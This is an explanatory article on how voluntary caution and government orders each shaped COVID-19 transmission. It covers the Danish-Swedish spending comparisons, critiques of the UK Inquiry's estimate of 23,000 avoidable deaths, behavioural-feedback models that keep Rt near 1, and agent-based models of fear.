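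*Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) compared spending by about 860,000 Danske Bank customers in Denmark and Sweden, where outbreaks had begun at almost the same time. Denmark announced on 11 March that it would close schools, universities and non-essential public offices. A week later it closed shopping malls, nightclubs and hairdressers and restricted restaurants to takeaway. Swedish businesses mostly stayed open. By 5 April, spending had dropped by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden, relative to the team's estimate of spending without the pandemic. The version published later that year, *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity*, gives a 95% interval of 3 to 5 percentage points for the difference.

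That difference is between Danish law and Swedish advice, not between Danish law and no policy. Besides its advice to older people, Sweden banned large events, limited restaurants to seated customers and recommended that employers let staff work from home. The 25% drop therefore includes any effect of the advice.

Sweden and Denmark differed far more in deaths than in spending. When Andersen and colleagues wrote, weekly deaths from all causes were still about 40% above normal in Sweden but only about 2% above normal in Denmark. Part of the reason is that the Danish shutdown lowered spending among adults under 30 and raised it among people over 70. These changes offset each other in total spending, but a young person's evening in a bar spreads more infection than a pensioner's trip to a shop. In the University of Copenhagen's *In Scandinavia, corona restrictions only led to minor drop in consumer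 spending*, the researchers suggested that the shutdown had probably curbed the spread among the young and so spared older Danes some of the isolation that older Swedes endured.

Death rates in the two countries diverged about two weeks after the Danish shutdown, but a fatal infection usually takes about three weeks to kill. Some of the gap therefore probably began before the shutdown could have had much effect. Even so, countries with similar falls in spending can clearly have different epidemics.

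### What an order does besides forbidding

Border comparisons underestimate a stay-at-home order's effect if the order also keeps people home across the border. Elenev and co-authors found that when an American county issued an order, movement also fell in the county next door. Part of the fall came from losing visitors from the county under the order, but movement by the neighbouring county's own residents fell even more. The researchers concluded that orders work by spreading information. If a resident of Davenport, Iowa, stays in because Illinois has just locked down, a border comparison counts that as voluntary and subtracts it from the effect of the Illinois order.

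Gupta and co-authors studied earlier and milder government actions. Between 1 March and 11 April, the average time Americans spent at home rose from 9.1 to 13.9 hours a day. They estimated that it would have reached only 11.3 hours without state emergency declarations, which therefore account for 55% of the increase. Emergency declarations place almost no restrictions on ordinary residents, and the researchers likewise thought that early state policies had worked mainly by informing people about the epidemic.

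| Comparison | Total change | Part credited to government |
|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson: visits to US businesses | Down 60% | About 7 points, from shelter-in-place orders |
| Andersen and colleagues: spending in Denmark | Down 29% | About 4 points, from the shutdown compared with Swedish advice |
| Gupta and co-authors: time at home in the US | Up 4.8 hours a day | 55%, from emergency declarations |

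These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different effects. Goolsbee and Syverson estimated how much further compulsion changed behaviour once people had heard the news, while Gupta and co-authors also counted the effect of a government delivering that news.

An order can also make people cautious sooner. Yan, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring voluntary and policy-induced social distancing behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used location data to compare how orders and local cases and deaths affected the time Americans spent at home. The median county that issued a stay-at-home order had about two reported cases at the time. After the order, its residents stayed at home as much as they would have with 29 more cases and no order. Going from two cases to 31 takes about four doublings, or 12 days if cases double every three days. By this rough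 estimate, the order made residents as cautious in a day as fear alone would have made them in 12 days.

Yan and colleagues accept that the order partly replaced a voluntary response that was coming anyway. The order therefore looks weak in a study of total behaviour over the spring, even though changing behaviour earlier is valuable in itself.

Many people also cannot afford to stay at home, even if they fear infection. A waiter who stays at home while the restaurant is open may lose the job. If the government closes the restaurant and pays part of the wages, as Britain did from March 2020 through its furlough scheme, the waiter can stay at home without risking the job. SafeGraph's visit counts excluded the businesses' employees, so Goolsbee and Syverson's 7% covers only customers and could not have captured this effect.

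Syverson still saw a sound economic case for orders that go beyond the precautions people choose to take. He told Chicago Booth, the university's business school, that people take precautions until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, and ignore most of the harm of infecting others. The Danish figures fit this reasoning, since the shutdown mainly restrained the young, who were least at risk from the virus.

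Comparisons across many countries have not shown more firmly how much of the change was voluntary and how much was due to lockdowns. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, related economic growth in 42 countries to the strictness of lockdowns and to death rates, which they used as a measure of voluntary distancing. The death rate was important in some of their statistical models, but the lockdown mattered more in those that followed each country over time. The result can depend on the method because there are so few countries and, in most of them, deaths and restrictions rose together.

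### When transmission can change only on policy dates

Researchers who estimated transmission directly, instead of movement or spending, often attributed most of the fall in transmission to government orders. The best-known example is *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), also from Imperial College London. The team used deaths in 11 European countries to infer the number of earlier infections, and estimated that lockdowns had reduced transmission by 81%. They stated that their model treats any change in Rt as an immediate response to an intervention rather than a gradual change in behaviour.

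A made-up example shows the effect of this assumption. Suppose that R starts at 2.4, that frightened people bring it down to 1.4 over the first three weeks of March, and that a lockdown on 23 March then cuts transmission by 43%, taking R to 0.8. A model in which R can change only on 23 March must have a high R before that date to fit the early growth and a low R afterwards to fit the decline. If the fitted values are 2.4 and 0.8, the model attributes the whole 67% cut to the lockdown, including the part caused by voluntary changes in behaviour.

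Flaxman and colleagues included several measures besides lockdown in their model, such as school closures and bans on public events, and the model could attribute part of the fall in transmission to each. But most governments introduced these measures within days of one another, which made their effects hard to separate. The model also had to attribute the effect of people's own caution to the measures, even if that caution began before the first of them or grew between them.

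The mistake is hard to detect from death counts. The time from infection to death varies by weeks between patients, so sudden and gradual drops in infections produce very similar death curves.

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, tested how much the assumption mattered for Britain. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2022), he reconstructed the dates of fatal infections without tying them to policy, and found that such infections had probably begun to decline before the full lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues' model gave the same result once he relaxed its assumption about R. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood, Wit and colleagues complained more broadly that questionable statistics had influenced British policy and public opinion during the pandemic.

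Wood's dates depend on his assumption about how long fatal infections take to kill. If the true time was several days shorter, the peak would move past 23 March. An early peak would not rule out an effect of policy, since the government had asked the public on 16 March to avoid social contact. His work does show that the deaths can be explained without a sudden drop on the day of the lockdown, although the model required one.

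A modeller who attributes every fall in contacts to fear will credit fear with the effects of official measures. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a model with a "fear of infection" parameter, which lowers demand in customer-facing industries by 14% at the peak of the epidemic. The modellers warn that this value combines the effects of official measures and changes in behaviour, so it should not be read as the effect of fear alone. They had no data from a place without official measures to help them separate the two.

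### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

This problem of attribution became a public dispute in Britain. On 20 November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its Module 2 report, on political decision-making. Its executive summary said "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week before the real one, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* repeats the number.

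The estimate came from Neil Ferguson's evidence to the Inquiry and from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). Knock and colleagues, who included Ferguson, used a compartmental model of each of England's seven health-service regions instead of the agent-based simulation of Report 9. The model had separate compartments for care homes and hospital wards, and they fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. When they reran the spring in the model with the lockdown a week earlier, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600.

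The 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, or about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer than 48,600. The interval covers uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not about whether people would have behaved as they do in the rerun.

In this model the transmission rate follows straight lines that can change slope only on dates when policy changed. Transmission can therefore decline gradually between two dates, rather than in a sudden step. But the model has no separate term for voluntary caution. If people cancelled trips in mid-March because of the news from Italy, their caution makes the line steeper. When the modellers move the policy dates a week earlier, the whole slope moves with them, including the part that policy didn't cause.

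The rerun by Knock and colleagues brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March, as Ferguson confirmed to the Office for Statistics Regulation. Knock and colleagues had described it as an earlier lockdown, and the Inquiry accepted that description. The 23,000 figure therefore refers to a scenario in which the advice came on about 9 March and the lockdown on about 16 March. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter sent to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026, the regulator's director general, Ed Humpherson, warned that the summary risked misleading readers about this, and that "established" overstated the certainty of the result. He did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

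The simpler model in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of how much difference the extra week of advice makes. In their fit to England's confirmed cases, new cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by about 6% a day after the advice, then shrank by about 4% a day after the lockdown. Bringing both the advice and the lockdown forward by a week removes seven days of growth at 21%, which makes the epidemic 3.8 times smaller (1.21⁷ ≈ 3.8), a reduction of 74%. Arnold and colleagues estimated that this would have meant about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June.

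Bringing forward only the lockdown removes seven days of growth at 6% instead. With the same growth rates, cases then fall by between 32% and 42%, depending on which of the team's best-fitting dates one uses, which would mean roughly 15,000 to 20,000 fewer deaths. So about half of the benefit in their model comes from earlier advice and whatever else slowed the virus at that time. The split in Knock and colleagues' model may be different, but the exercise shows that the Inquiry's error in describing the rerun matters.

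Even the effect of the earlier advice may be overestimated. Arnold and colleagues assumed that policy caused every change in growth, arguing that an epidemic is unlikely to slow naturally while most people are still susceptible. That is a good argument against immunity as the cause, but fear could also have slowed growth by leading people to change their behaviour without being told to.

By their own dates, growth in confirmed cases slowed between 20 and 23 March, only three to six days after the advice took effect, whereas the lockdown's effect took 10 to 14 days to appear. Newly infected people need time to fall ill and get a test, so three days is implausibly quick. If the longer delay applies to both changes, infections began to slow between about 7 and 13 March, before the government asked the public to keep its distance. Early case counts are too erratic to show for certain when infections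 began to slow, but they fit Wood's reconstruction better than the idea that people waited for instructions.

Imposing lockdown laws earlier has less effect when people are already meeting less. *Estimating time-dependent contact* reports similar reruns for the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland. In most of them, an earlier lockdown clearly reduced hospital admissions over the next 50 days. The exception was the second lockdown, which followed a period of falling contacts. Moving it a week earlier had no clear effect in either place.

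*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports a related objection to the Inquiry's figure from two Oxford researchers, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argued that the model combines earlier legal restrictions with earlier voluntary behaviour change, so nobody can isolate the effect of the lockdown date. They are right about this, and Ferguson's clarification supports them. They also said, wrongly, that the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Science Translational Medicine* published Knock and colleagues' paper in July 2021.

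The British magazine UnHerd (2025) raised a different objection, citing a study in *Health Economics* that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that had imposed lockdown policies earlier. This is evidence against a claim that an earlier legal start date alone would halve the death toll. But people in the countries that acted late may already have been staying at home, so reducing contacts earlier could still have saved many lives.

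In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" had been too definitive. He pointed out that the main report says, more carefully, that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. He wrote that Hallett based her conclusion that the lockdown came a week too late on all the evidence, and that the model only illustrated it. In his view, the clarification about voluntary measures did not change the position.

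This is a reasonable defence of the broader finding. With infections growing by a fifth every day, anything that reduced contacts a week sooner, whether law, official advice or fear, would have saved many lives. The Inquiry also found that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary, which fits a rerun that moves the advice as well. But it is a poor defence of the number, because the summary attributed 23,000 deaths to the date of the mandatory lockdown alone, and the model had changed more than that date.

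Both the Inquiry and most of its critics overlooked another assumption, that people's behaviour would not respond to the number of deaths. When Knock and colleagues instead delayed the lockdown by a week, modelled deaths rose to 132,800. Like Report 9's mitigation runs, this rerun leaves out any extra caution as deaths mount, so a delay would probably have caused fewer extra deaths than the model estimated. With an earlier lockdown and half as many deaths in April, people would have had less to fear, and some would have returned to their normal lives sooner.

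## How fear of infection feeds back on transmission

Modellers who build behavioural feedback into an epidemic model often base it on deaths, because recorded case counts depend heavily on how many people get tested.

People respond late when they respond to deaths, because deaths follow infections by about three weeks. Once people cancel meetings, or a government closes bars or schools, new infections start to fall. Deaths keep rising for a few more weeks, because the next people to die caught the virus before anyone changed their habits. When deaths fall and people relax, infections rise again unless enough of the population is immune by then.

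### Formulas for the response

The response function is the formula that turns perceived risk into a reduction in transmission. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, used this one in a model they named SEIRb, where the b stands for behaviour:

β = β0 × w / (1 + αf)^γ

β0 is the transmission rate when nobody is afraid, and w is a seasonal factor that lowers transmission slightly in warm weather. Perceived risk, f, follows the daily death rate with a lag: each day it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between itself and the current figure. α sets how strongly people respond to each death, and γ sets how steeply the response builds. (This γ is an exponent, unrelated to the recovery rate in the SEIR equations.) The model has one lag for rising deaths and another for falling deaths, since people and governments may take fright faster than they calm down.

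Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, compared three simpler formulas, with f as the current number of deaths per day and a single parameter, ζ, for the strength of the response:

- exponential: β = β0 × exp(−ζf)
- rational: β = β0 / (1 + ζf)
- mixed: β = β0 × exp(−ζf) / (1 + ζf)

The rational form is SEIRb's formula with an exponent of 1 and no seasons or lag. "Rational" refers to the fraction, not to sensible behaviour. With ζ at 0.05, the strongest response that Pant and colleagues allowed for, the formulas give these results:

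| Form | Transmission left at 10 deaths a day | At 50 | At 100 | Daily deaths at which Rt = 1, if R0 is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 67% | 29% | 17% | 30 |
| Exponential | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | 18 |
| Mixed | 40% | 2% | 0.1% | 10 |

The rational and exponential forms are hard to tell apart while deaths are low, but at 100 deaths a day they differ by a factor of about 25. Pant and colleagues found that transmission recovers fastest under the rational form and slowest under the mixed one. None of the three sets a minimum level of contact. The exponential and mixed forms become implausible in a severe epidemic, because a 99.3% cut in contacts would require people to stop seeing even those they live with.

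Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled a response closer to a threshold. They divided the transmission rate β by 1 + (f/fc)^k, where f is the death rate, fc is the death rate at which transmission halves, and k is the sharpness of the response. With k = 1, transmission falls by a third when the death rate is half of fc. With k = 4, it falls by only 6% at that death rate, but by 94% at twice fc.

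In all these formulas, people stop being cautious as soon as perceived risk returns to zero. Weitz and colleagues also tried a version with longer memory, which adds a term for cumulative deaths, (D/Dc)^k, to the denominator. Cumulative deaths never fall, so some caution is permanent, and in their simulations the epidemic declined quickly after its peak.

Another way to represent memory is to put cautious people in a separate state. In *Lattice Model for Influenza Spreading with Spontaneous Behavioral Changes*, susceptible people who become aware of the risk wash their hands more or wear masks. They meet as many people as before but are less likely to catch influenza from each contact. Each person loses this awareness after a random time. Caution therefore outlasts the danger and people relax one by one, whereas under a formula such as SEIRb's, everyone relaxes together when perceived risk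 falls.

Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023), in *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, assumed that people add or drop a proportion of their existing contacts each week, rather than choosing a level of contact directly. The change depends on how many cases there are and how fast the number is growing. The researchers compare this to a driver who controls the car with the pedals instead of picking a speed.

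### Why Rt tends towards 1

Leave out the seasons, and SEIRb's formula gives

Rt = R0 × S / (1 + αf)^γ

If Rt is above 1, infections grow and deaths follow. The rise in f makes the denominator larger, which lowers Rt. If Rt is below 1, deaths fall, the denominator shrinks and Rt rises. The two movements balance only when Rt equals 1, and solving for the death rate at that point gives

f = [(R0 × S)^(1/γ) − 1] / α

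With an R0 of 2.5, an exponent γ of 1, and an α of 0.3 for each daily death per million people, Rt reaches 1 at five deaths per million per day (1 + 0.3f = 2.5) while nearly everyone is susceptible. People have then cut their contacts by 60%. If 0.7% of infections are fatal, five deaths correspond to about 714 new infections per million per day. Over 100 days at that rate, the virus infects about 7% of the population and kills about 500 people per million. With fixed contacts and the same R0, it would eventually infect 89% and kill about 6,250 per million.

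The plateau declines slowly because S falls as people become immune. After 100 days the balancing death rate has dropped from 5 to about 4.4. If nothing else changed, about 21% of the population would have caught the virus after one year and 35% after two. The total would slowly approach the herd immunity threshold of 60% without overshooting it.

The infection fatality rate does not appear in the formula for the plateau. If the virus were twice as deadly, half as many infections would produce the same five deaths per million per day. A more fearful population has fewer deaths, and with α at 3 instead of 0.3, the plateau is half a death per million per day. Contacts are still 60% below normal, because that is the cut needed to bring an R0 of 2.5 down to 1.

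Weitz and colleagues' formula behaves similarly. They modelled a population of 10 million with an R0 of 3, a fatality rate of 1%, a sharpness of 2 and a critical level of 50 deaths a day. Deaths then level off at 50 × √2, or about 71 a day, while most of the population is still susceptible.

Rt can stay below 1 if people remain cautious after the danger has passed. *How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic* (2026) describes a model in which immunity wears off. Without behaviour change, the disease returns in smaller and smaller waves and settles at a constant level. In one run with behaviour change, the first wave is smaller, and enough people keep up their precautions afterwards to keep Rt below 1, so the disease dies out.

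Jadbabaie and colleagues got the opposite result when they fitted their rule to weekly cases in the American states and 110 countries. Under most of the fitted rules, cases settled at a constant level above zero, and none of the rules led to elimination. This was likely because their formula contains the logarithm of the case count, which falls without limit as cases approach zero. The fewer the cases, the more strongly the formula increases contacts. They suggested that populations wanting to eliminate the virus should react to cumulative cases, an approach similar to Weitz and colleagues' use of cumulative deaths.

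### How delay turns a plateau into waves

The plateau calculation assumes that people know today's danger today. Suppose instead that each infected person infects others a week later, that those who die do so three weeks after infection, and that people react at once to the deaths they hear about. Starting from one infection per million per day, and with the same R0, α and fatality rate as before, the epidemic runs like this:

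| Week | New infections per million per day | Deaths per million per day | Rt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 580 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 2,700 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 4,600 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 14 | 200 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 17 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 26 | 2,500 | 4 | 0.9 |

In week 7, infections are close to the plateau level of 714, but people see only 0.3 deaths per million per day and have reduced their contacts by 8%. By the time deaths pass five, infections are more than six times the plateau level. Deaths then climb to 32, and people stay at home out of fear although the outbreak has largely ended. By week 17 there are almost no infections, and soon almost no deaths, so people go out again and a second wave grows. It peaks in week 26 at about half the height of the first, partly because more people are immune. Without the delay, infections would have climbed to about 700 and then slowly declined.

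Real waves would rise and fall less sharply than this. Times from infection to death vary, so deaths from each week's infections are spread over several weeks, and nobody can cut their contacts by 90%, as the formula requires in week 14. People also react to cases and hospital admissions, which rise earlier than deaths. But Weitz and colleagues found the same pattern in their more realistic model, where lengthening the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days made the swings larger.

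*Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) proves that repeated waves require a delay, or something like it. If transmission depends only on the current numbers of infected and susceptible people, infections rise to a single peak and then fall for good. Whenever infections are level, fear is level too, but the number of susceptible people is still falling. Rt is therefore falling too, so infections can start to fall at that point but cannot start to rise.

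The model in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2022) produces waves of infection with no built-in delay. It simulates up to 10 million people, each with their own willingness to take risks. This willingness drops at every step by an amount proportional to the share of people infected, and recovers when a person takes a risk and escapes infection. Because these changes accumulate over many steps, a person's caution depends on how bad the epidemic has been lately, which works much like a delay. There was one wave when willingness recovered slowly, and three or even nine when it recovered faster, each smaller than the last, while the average R approached 1.

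### How much an Rt near 1 proves

*A missing behavioural feedback in COVID-19 models is the key to several puzzles* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022), a commentary in *BMJ Global Health* by the SEIRb team, argues that feedback explains why the effective reproduction number stayed close to 1 in so many countries. Up to May 2022, it averaged 0.97 across all countries, and in 140 countries the average was between 0.9 and 1.1. The team considers this surprising because countries differ so much in wealth, crowding and customs. They also cite an earlier study of 92 nations by Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman as showing the pull towards 1 in data.

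Much of the regularity follows from arithmetic, though. If each round of infection takes a week, two years contain about 100 rounds. An R that stayed at 1.1 would multiply weekly cases by about 14,000, and an R that stayed at 0.9 would divide them by nearly 38,000. A country that still has a moderate number of cases after two years must therefore have had an average R close to 1, whatever the cause. Lockdowns, vaccines, new variants and fading immunity could all have contributed. The averages do rule out a single large wave that ends for good, which a simple model with fixed contacts and lasting immunity predicts.

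The shape of the first wave is a better test of this feedback, because few people were immune and no vaccine existed. Weitz and colleagues studied 17 American states up to June 2020. Deaths generally fell much more slowly than they had risen, and in Minnesota and North Carolina they barely fell. A model that includes short-term fear predicts this slow decline. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, had assumed in an early model that deaths would fall as fast as they rose.

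But in most of the 17 states, Google's location data showed people moving around more before deaths had peaked, whereas fear of deaths should keep people at home most when deaths are highest. New York and Washington were the main exceptions. Weitz and colleagues could reproduce the early rebound by assuming that people tired of distancing while lasting habits such as mask-wearing made each contact safer. They offered this only as a proof of concept, and they had added both mechanisms to a model that failed without them. People may also have been responding to cases or hospital admissions, which peak before deaths.

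### Why death tolls differed so much

By late 2022, COVID-19 deaths per head varied more than a hundredfold between countries. Rahmandad and colleagues report that these differences correlated only weakly with the age of the population, and little with mobility, health-care capacity, government measures or economic losses. They explain this with the plateau formula. Every country has to cut risky contacts by roughly the same amount to hold R at 1, so economic losses are similar, but more responsive countries make the cut at a lower death rate. The researchers conclude that countries could have saved many lives at little extra economic cost by reacting sooner, and largely did not have to choose between lives and livelihoods.

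The logic is sound if the feedback loop controls the epidemic, but it is a weak explanation of why one country had more deaths than another, because the modellers infer responsiveness mostly from cases and deaths. A country with few deaths and an R near 1 will appear highly responsive almost by definition, even if the real reason was closed borders, good contact tracing or a failure to record deaths. The 92-nation study also estimated under-reporting, but measuring responsiveness separately, for example by surveying how people react to a given death toll, would be a much stronger test.

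The same reasoning can change advice on vaccines. If the most cautious people are already protecting themselves, vaccinating them first prevents fewer infections than a fixed-contact model predicts. Rahmandad replicated a well-known American study that had favoured vaccinating the elderly first, and found that vaccinating people with many contacts first saved more lives once the model included the response to risk. This result depends on older people being able to keep avoiding infection while they wait, which care home residents, for example, cannot do.

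### Other explanations for plateaus and waves

Infections can also level off early because people differ. Those who are most susceptible, or who meet the most people, tend to catch the virus first, and the people who remain are harder to infect. Gabriela Gomes and co-workers argued in 2020 that this could greatly lower the herd immunity threshold. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary widely, then

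Rt = R0 × S^(1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. With R0 at 2.5, the threshold is 60% if everyone is alike and 37% if v is 1. It falls further, to 26%, if people differ by that much in their number of contacts, because sociable people are more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on.

This formula fits the unexpectedly early slowdown in Manaus, at about 36% infected, with a v of about 0.9 and no change in behaviour. It is less convincing as an explanation for the low infection rates in most of Europe in mid-2020. Immunity of this kind should have lasted for months, but large second waves followed that autumn.

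Alexei Tkachenko and co-workers answered that objection by letting people's social lives vary over time. Someone who goes out every night in March may stay in during June, while someone else does the reverse. The most active people become immune first, which slows the epidemic, but new people keep taking their place, so the protection is temporary. Manrubia and Zanette list random variation in social activity alongside awareness of deaths as published explanations for the COVID-19 plateaus. The death curve cannot separate the two, but surveys of contacts can help, because only fear requires average contacts to be lower than normal during a plateau. In Britain contacts had fallen by about three-quarters in late March 2020, so variation was at most part of the explanation there, although the lockdown had also begun by then.

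Weather, new variants and fading immunity could also produce waves. According to the *BMJ Global Health* commentary, countries had between three and seven peaks by 2022, often at different times of year and different intervals, and many peaks did not coincide with a new dominant variant. This makes it unlikely that any one of these causes explains all the waves, but several can operate together, and SEIRb itself includes a seasonal factor.

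Government policy is harder to separate from fear, because governments can also tighten restrictions as infections rise and relax them as infections fall. In Report 9's suppression runs, distancing switched on and off according to the number of intensive-care cases. A later IHME model reimposed restrictions when daily deaths passed eight per million. Either rule keeps Rt near 1 on average, even if no individual is afraid. Rahmandad and colleagues deliberately combine individuals and governments in their response function. This makes sense for predicting deaths, but a good fit does not show whether individuals or governments were responding. Rypdal, Bianchi and Rypdal (2020), in *Intervention Fatigue is the Primary Cause of Strong Secondary Waves*, used a similar social response and attributed Europe's second waves to growing weariness with restrictions.

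### Steven Riley's draft of 9 March 2020

Voluntary caution, which people sometimes cite as a reason why lockdowns were unnecessary, first became prominent in Britain's COVID-19 debate as an argument for suppression. The government was still planning for mitigation at the time. Steven Riley, one of the Report 9 team, belonged to SPI-M-O, the committee of modellers that reported to the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE).

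The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023) records how Riley came to challenge that plan. Early in the year he had told colleagues that people might change their behaviour with or without orders, and that this might slow the pandemic enough to make vaccines worth the investment. On 1 March he circulated a draft paper comparing 464,000 deaths in a rapid wave with 148 under immediate suppression. According to Riley, Neil Ferguson replied that "everyone in policy circles" knew R could be brought below 1, but that there was no appetite for the draconian measures required. About a week later Ferguson said he did not want the paper to be an official report of Imperial's response team, and suggested submitting it to a journal.

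On 9 March, after hearing on the radio that ministers might discuss social distancing, Riley wrote to the committee's secretariat and to Graham Medley, one of its chairs. He urged them to support closing schools, working from home and any other possible distancing for three weeks. Medley answered that full measures would save lives but at enormous cost. Riley replied that he had seen no economic analysis to support the alternative. At six the next morning he sent a new draft to Jeremy Farrar, a member of SAGE, and asked whether to circulate it. After a couple of hours' sleep, he sent it to the whole committee without waiting for an answer.

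In the draft *Mitigation of COVID-19 epidemics will likely fail*, Riley (2020) pointed out that mitigation plans drew on the 1918 influenza pandemic, when behaviour changed only modestly. During the later outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola, people who knew how dangerous the disease was cut their contacts substantially, whatever the official policy. He expected people to do the same once COVID-19 patients filled every critical-care bed. The fatality rate would then rise from about 1% to about 5%, and the authorities would have to stop people from leaving the worst-hit areas to find a hospital elsewhere.

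His compartmental model had 66 million people, an R0 of 2.0 and no age groups or geography. If mitigation had already brought R down to 1.3, frightened people needed to cut transmission by only another 23% to bring it to 1.0. These were the results for the first 18 months:

| Scenario | Infections | Deaths | Immune people, as a share of the 33 million needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.2 million | 2.65 million | 161% |
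| Mitigation as planned | 34.9 million | 1.74 million | 106% |
| Mitigation, but R falls to 1.0 when critical care fills | 9.2 million | 446,000 | 28% |
| The same, but people react only at twice that capacity | 16.7 million | 807,000 | 51% |
| The same, but R falls only to 1.1 | 16.9 million | 834,000 | 51% |
| Containment | 274,000 | 2,670 | 1% |

In Riley's model, fear of infection saves about 1.3 million lives compared with mitigation as planned. He still called the result a failure, because the appeal of mitigation was that it would end. The planned version is over after seven months and leaves the population immune. With fear included, the epidemic plateaus with hospitals full, and after 18 months the country has just over a quarter of the immunity it needs. Riley expected the economy to suffer about as much as it would under containment, because people would stay away from shops and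 workplaces anyway.

The number of deaths depends heavily on the 5% fatality rate, which applied to nearly all the infections in that run. A 1% rate would have produced about 92,000 deaths. The conclusion that mitigation would stall is more robust. Riley assumed that people would react only when critical care was full, but people in the United States and Sweden were avoiding contact well before their hospitals reached that point. An earlier reaction would mean a lower plateau with fewer deaths, and an even longer wait for herd immunity.

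Riley took the argument further in a short paper, *Low critical care capacity and high severity of COVID-19* (2020). The government's publication page lists it among the papers SAGE considered on 16 March, the day Report 9 came out. By then, advisers were discussing switching strict measures on and off to keep intensive care about half full. Riley observed that R would average 1 under that policy and be just below 1 under containment. The restrictions would therefore have to be about equally severe, so 18 months with many infections could not be cheaper than 18 months with few. Rahmandad and colleagues made essentially the same case two and a half years later. The public learned of the 9 March draft in June, from Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020).

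Containment also had a difficulty that Riley's model left out. With only 2,670 deaths in 18 months, people would have had little to frighten them, and in a feedback model contacts then recover and Rt rises back above 1. Something other than fear would have had to keep transmission down. Riley hoped that a fixed period of strict distancing would give the government time to build up testing and other technology, as China, South Korea and Singapore were doing. He did not claim this was certain to work, but argued that even a failed attempt would gain time and knowledge.

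## How simulated people decide what to do

A response function such as SEIRb's applies one formula to an entire population. In an agent-based model, the modeller has to write a rule for each simulated person that specifies what the agent observes, how it decides and how its contacts then change. Modellers have borrowed such rules from psychology, economics and the physics of gases.

| Kind of rule | What the agent observes | How it decides | What changes |
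|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Cases, deaths or precautions, nearby or overall | Acts once the number passes a set level | Stays at home or takes a precaution |
| Contagious fear | Sick or frightened people | Catches fear by chance, much like a virus | Hides, flees or protects itself |
| Costs and benefits | Its own risk of infection | Picks the activity with the best expected outcome | Meets people, works or shops less |
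| Health beliefs | How likely and serious illness seems, and whether precautions work | Weighs reasons for and against a precaution | Adopts the precaution or doesn't |
| Needs | Its need for food, money, company and so on | Picks the action that best meets its needs | Goes somewhere else |
| Opinions | Other agents' opinions, and the news | Moves part of the way towards them | Becomes less likely to catch or pass on the virus |
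| Survey responses | Whatever the survey asked about | Follows the answers of similar respondents | Whatever they said they would do |

### Thresholds and contagious fear

A threshold is the simplest rule to program. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* (Kitson, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulation of the Buffalo area in New York State, with nearly a million agents. An agent in that simulation starts protecting itself against influenza when its risk of infection passes a certain level, or when enough of its contacts are already protecting themselves. The second rule, imitation, can make an agent cautious before there is a case nearby.

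The agents in *DEpiABS* (2026) watch figures for the whole population, including the share infected so far and the share of infections that ended in death. Each agent judges how bad these figures are using its own thresholds, with some randomness to represent irrationality, and then chooses where to go. An agent that watched only the share infected so far would never relax, because that share, like the cumulative deaths in Weitz and colleagues' formula, cannot fall.

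People can also become frightened because others are. In the 1990s, large numbers of people fled the Indian city of Surat during a plague scare that had little to do with confirmed cases. Epstein, Parker and colleagues (2008) had such episodes in mind in *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease*, where they modelled fear as a second infection. An agent can catch it from someone who is sick, frightened or both. Because fear has more sources than the disease, it spreads faster if both pass equally easily between people.

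Their simulation had 1,800 agents wandering over a 120-by-120 grid. The disease infected 99.9% of agents when all of them ignored their fear, 27.8% when all of them hid, and 64% when 90% hid and 10% fled. The fleeing agents moved only 15 squares, about 9% of the grid's diagonal, but a few carried the disease past the frightened agents around the outbreak and into places where nobody was hiding yet. When that 10% ignored their fear instead of fleeing, the disease infected only 32% or 35% of agents (the paper gives both figures).

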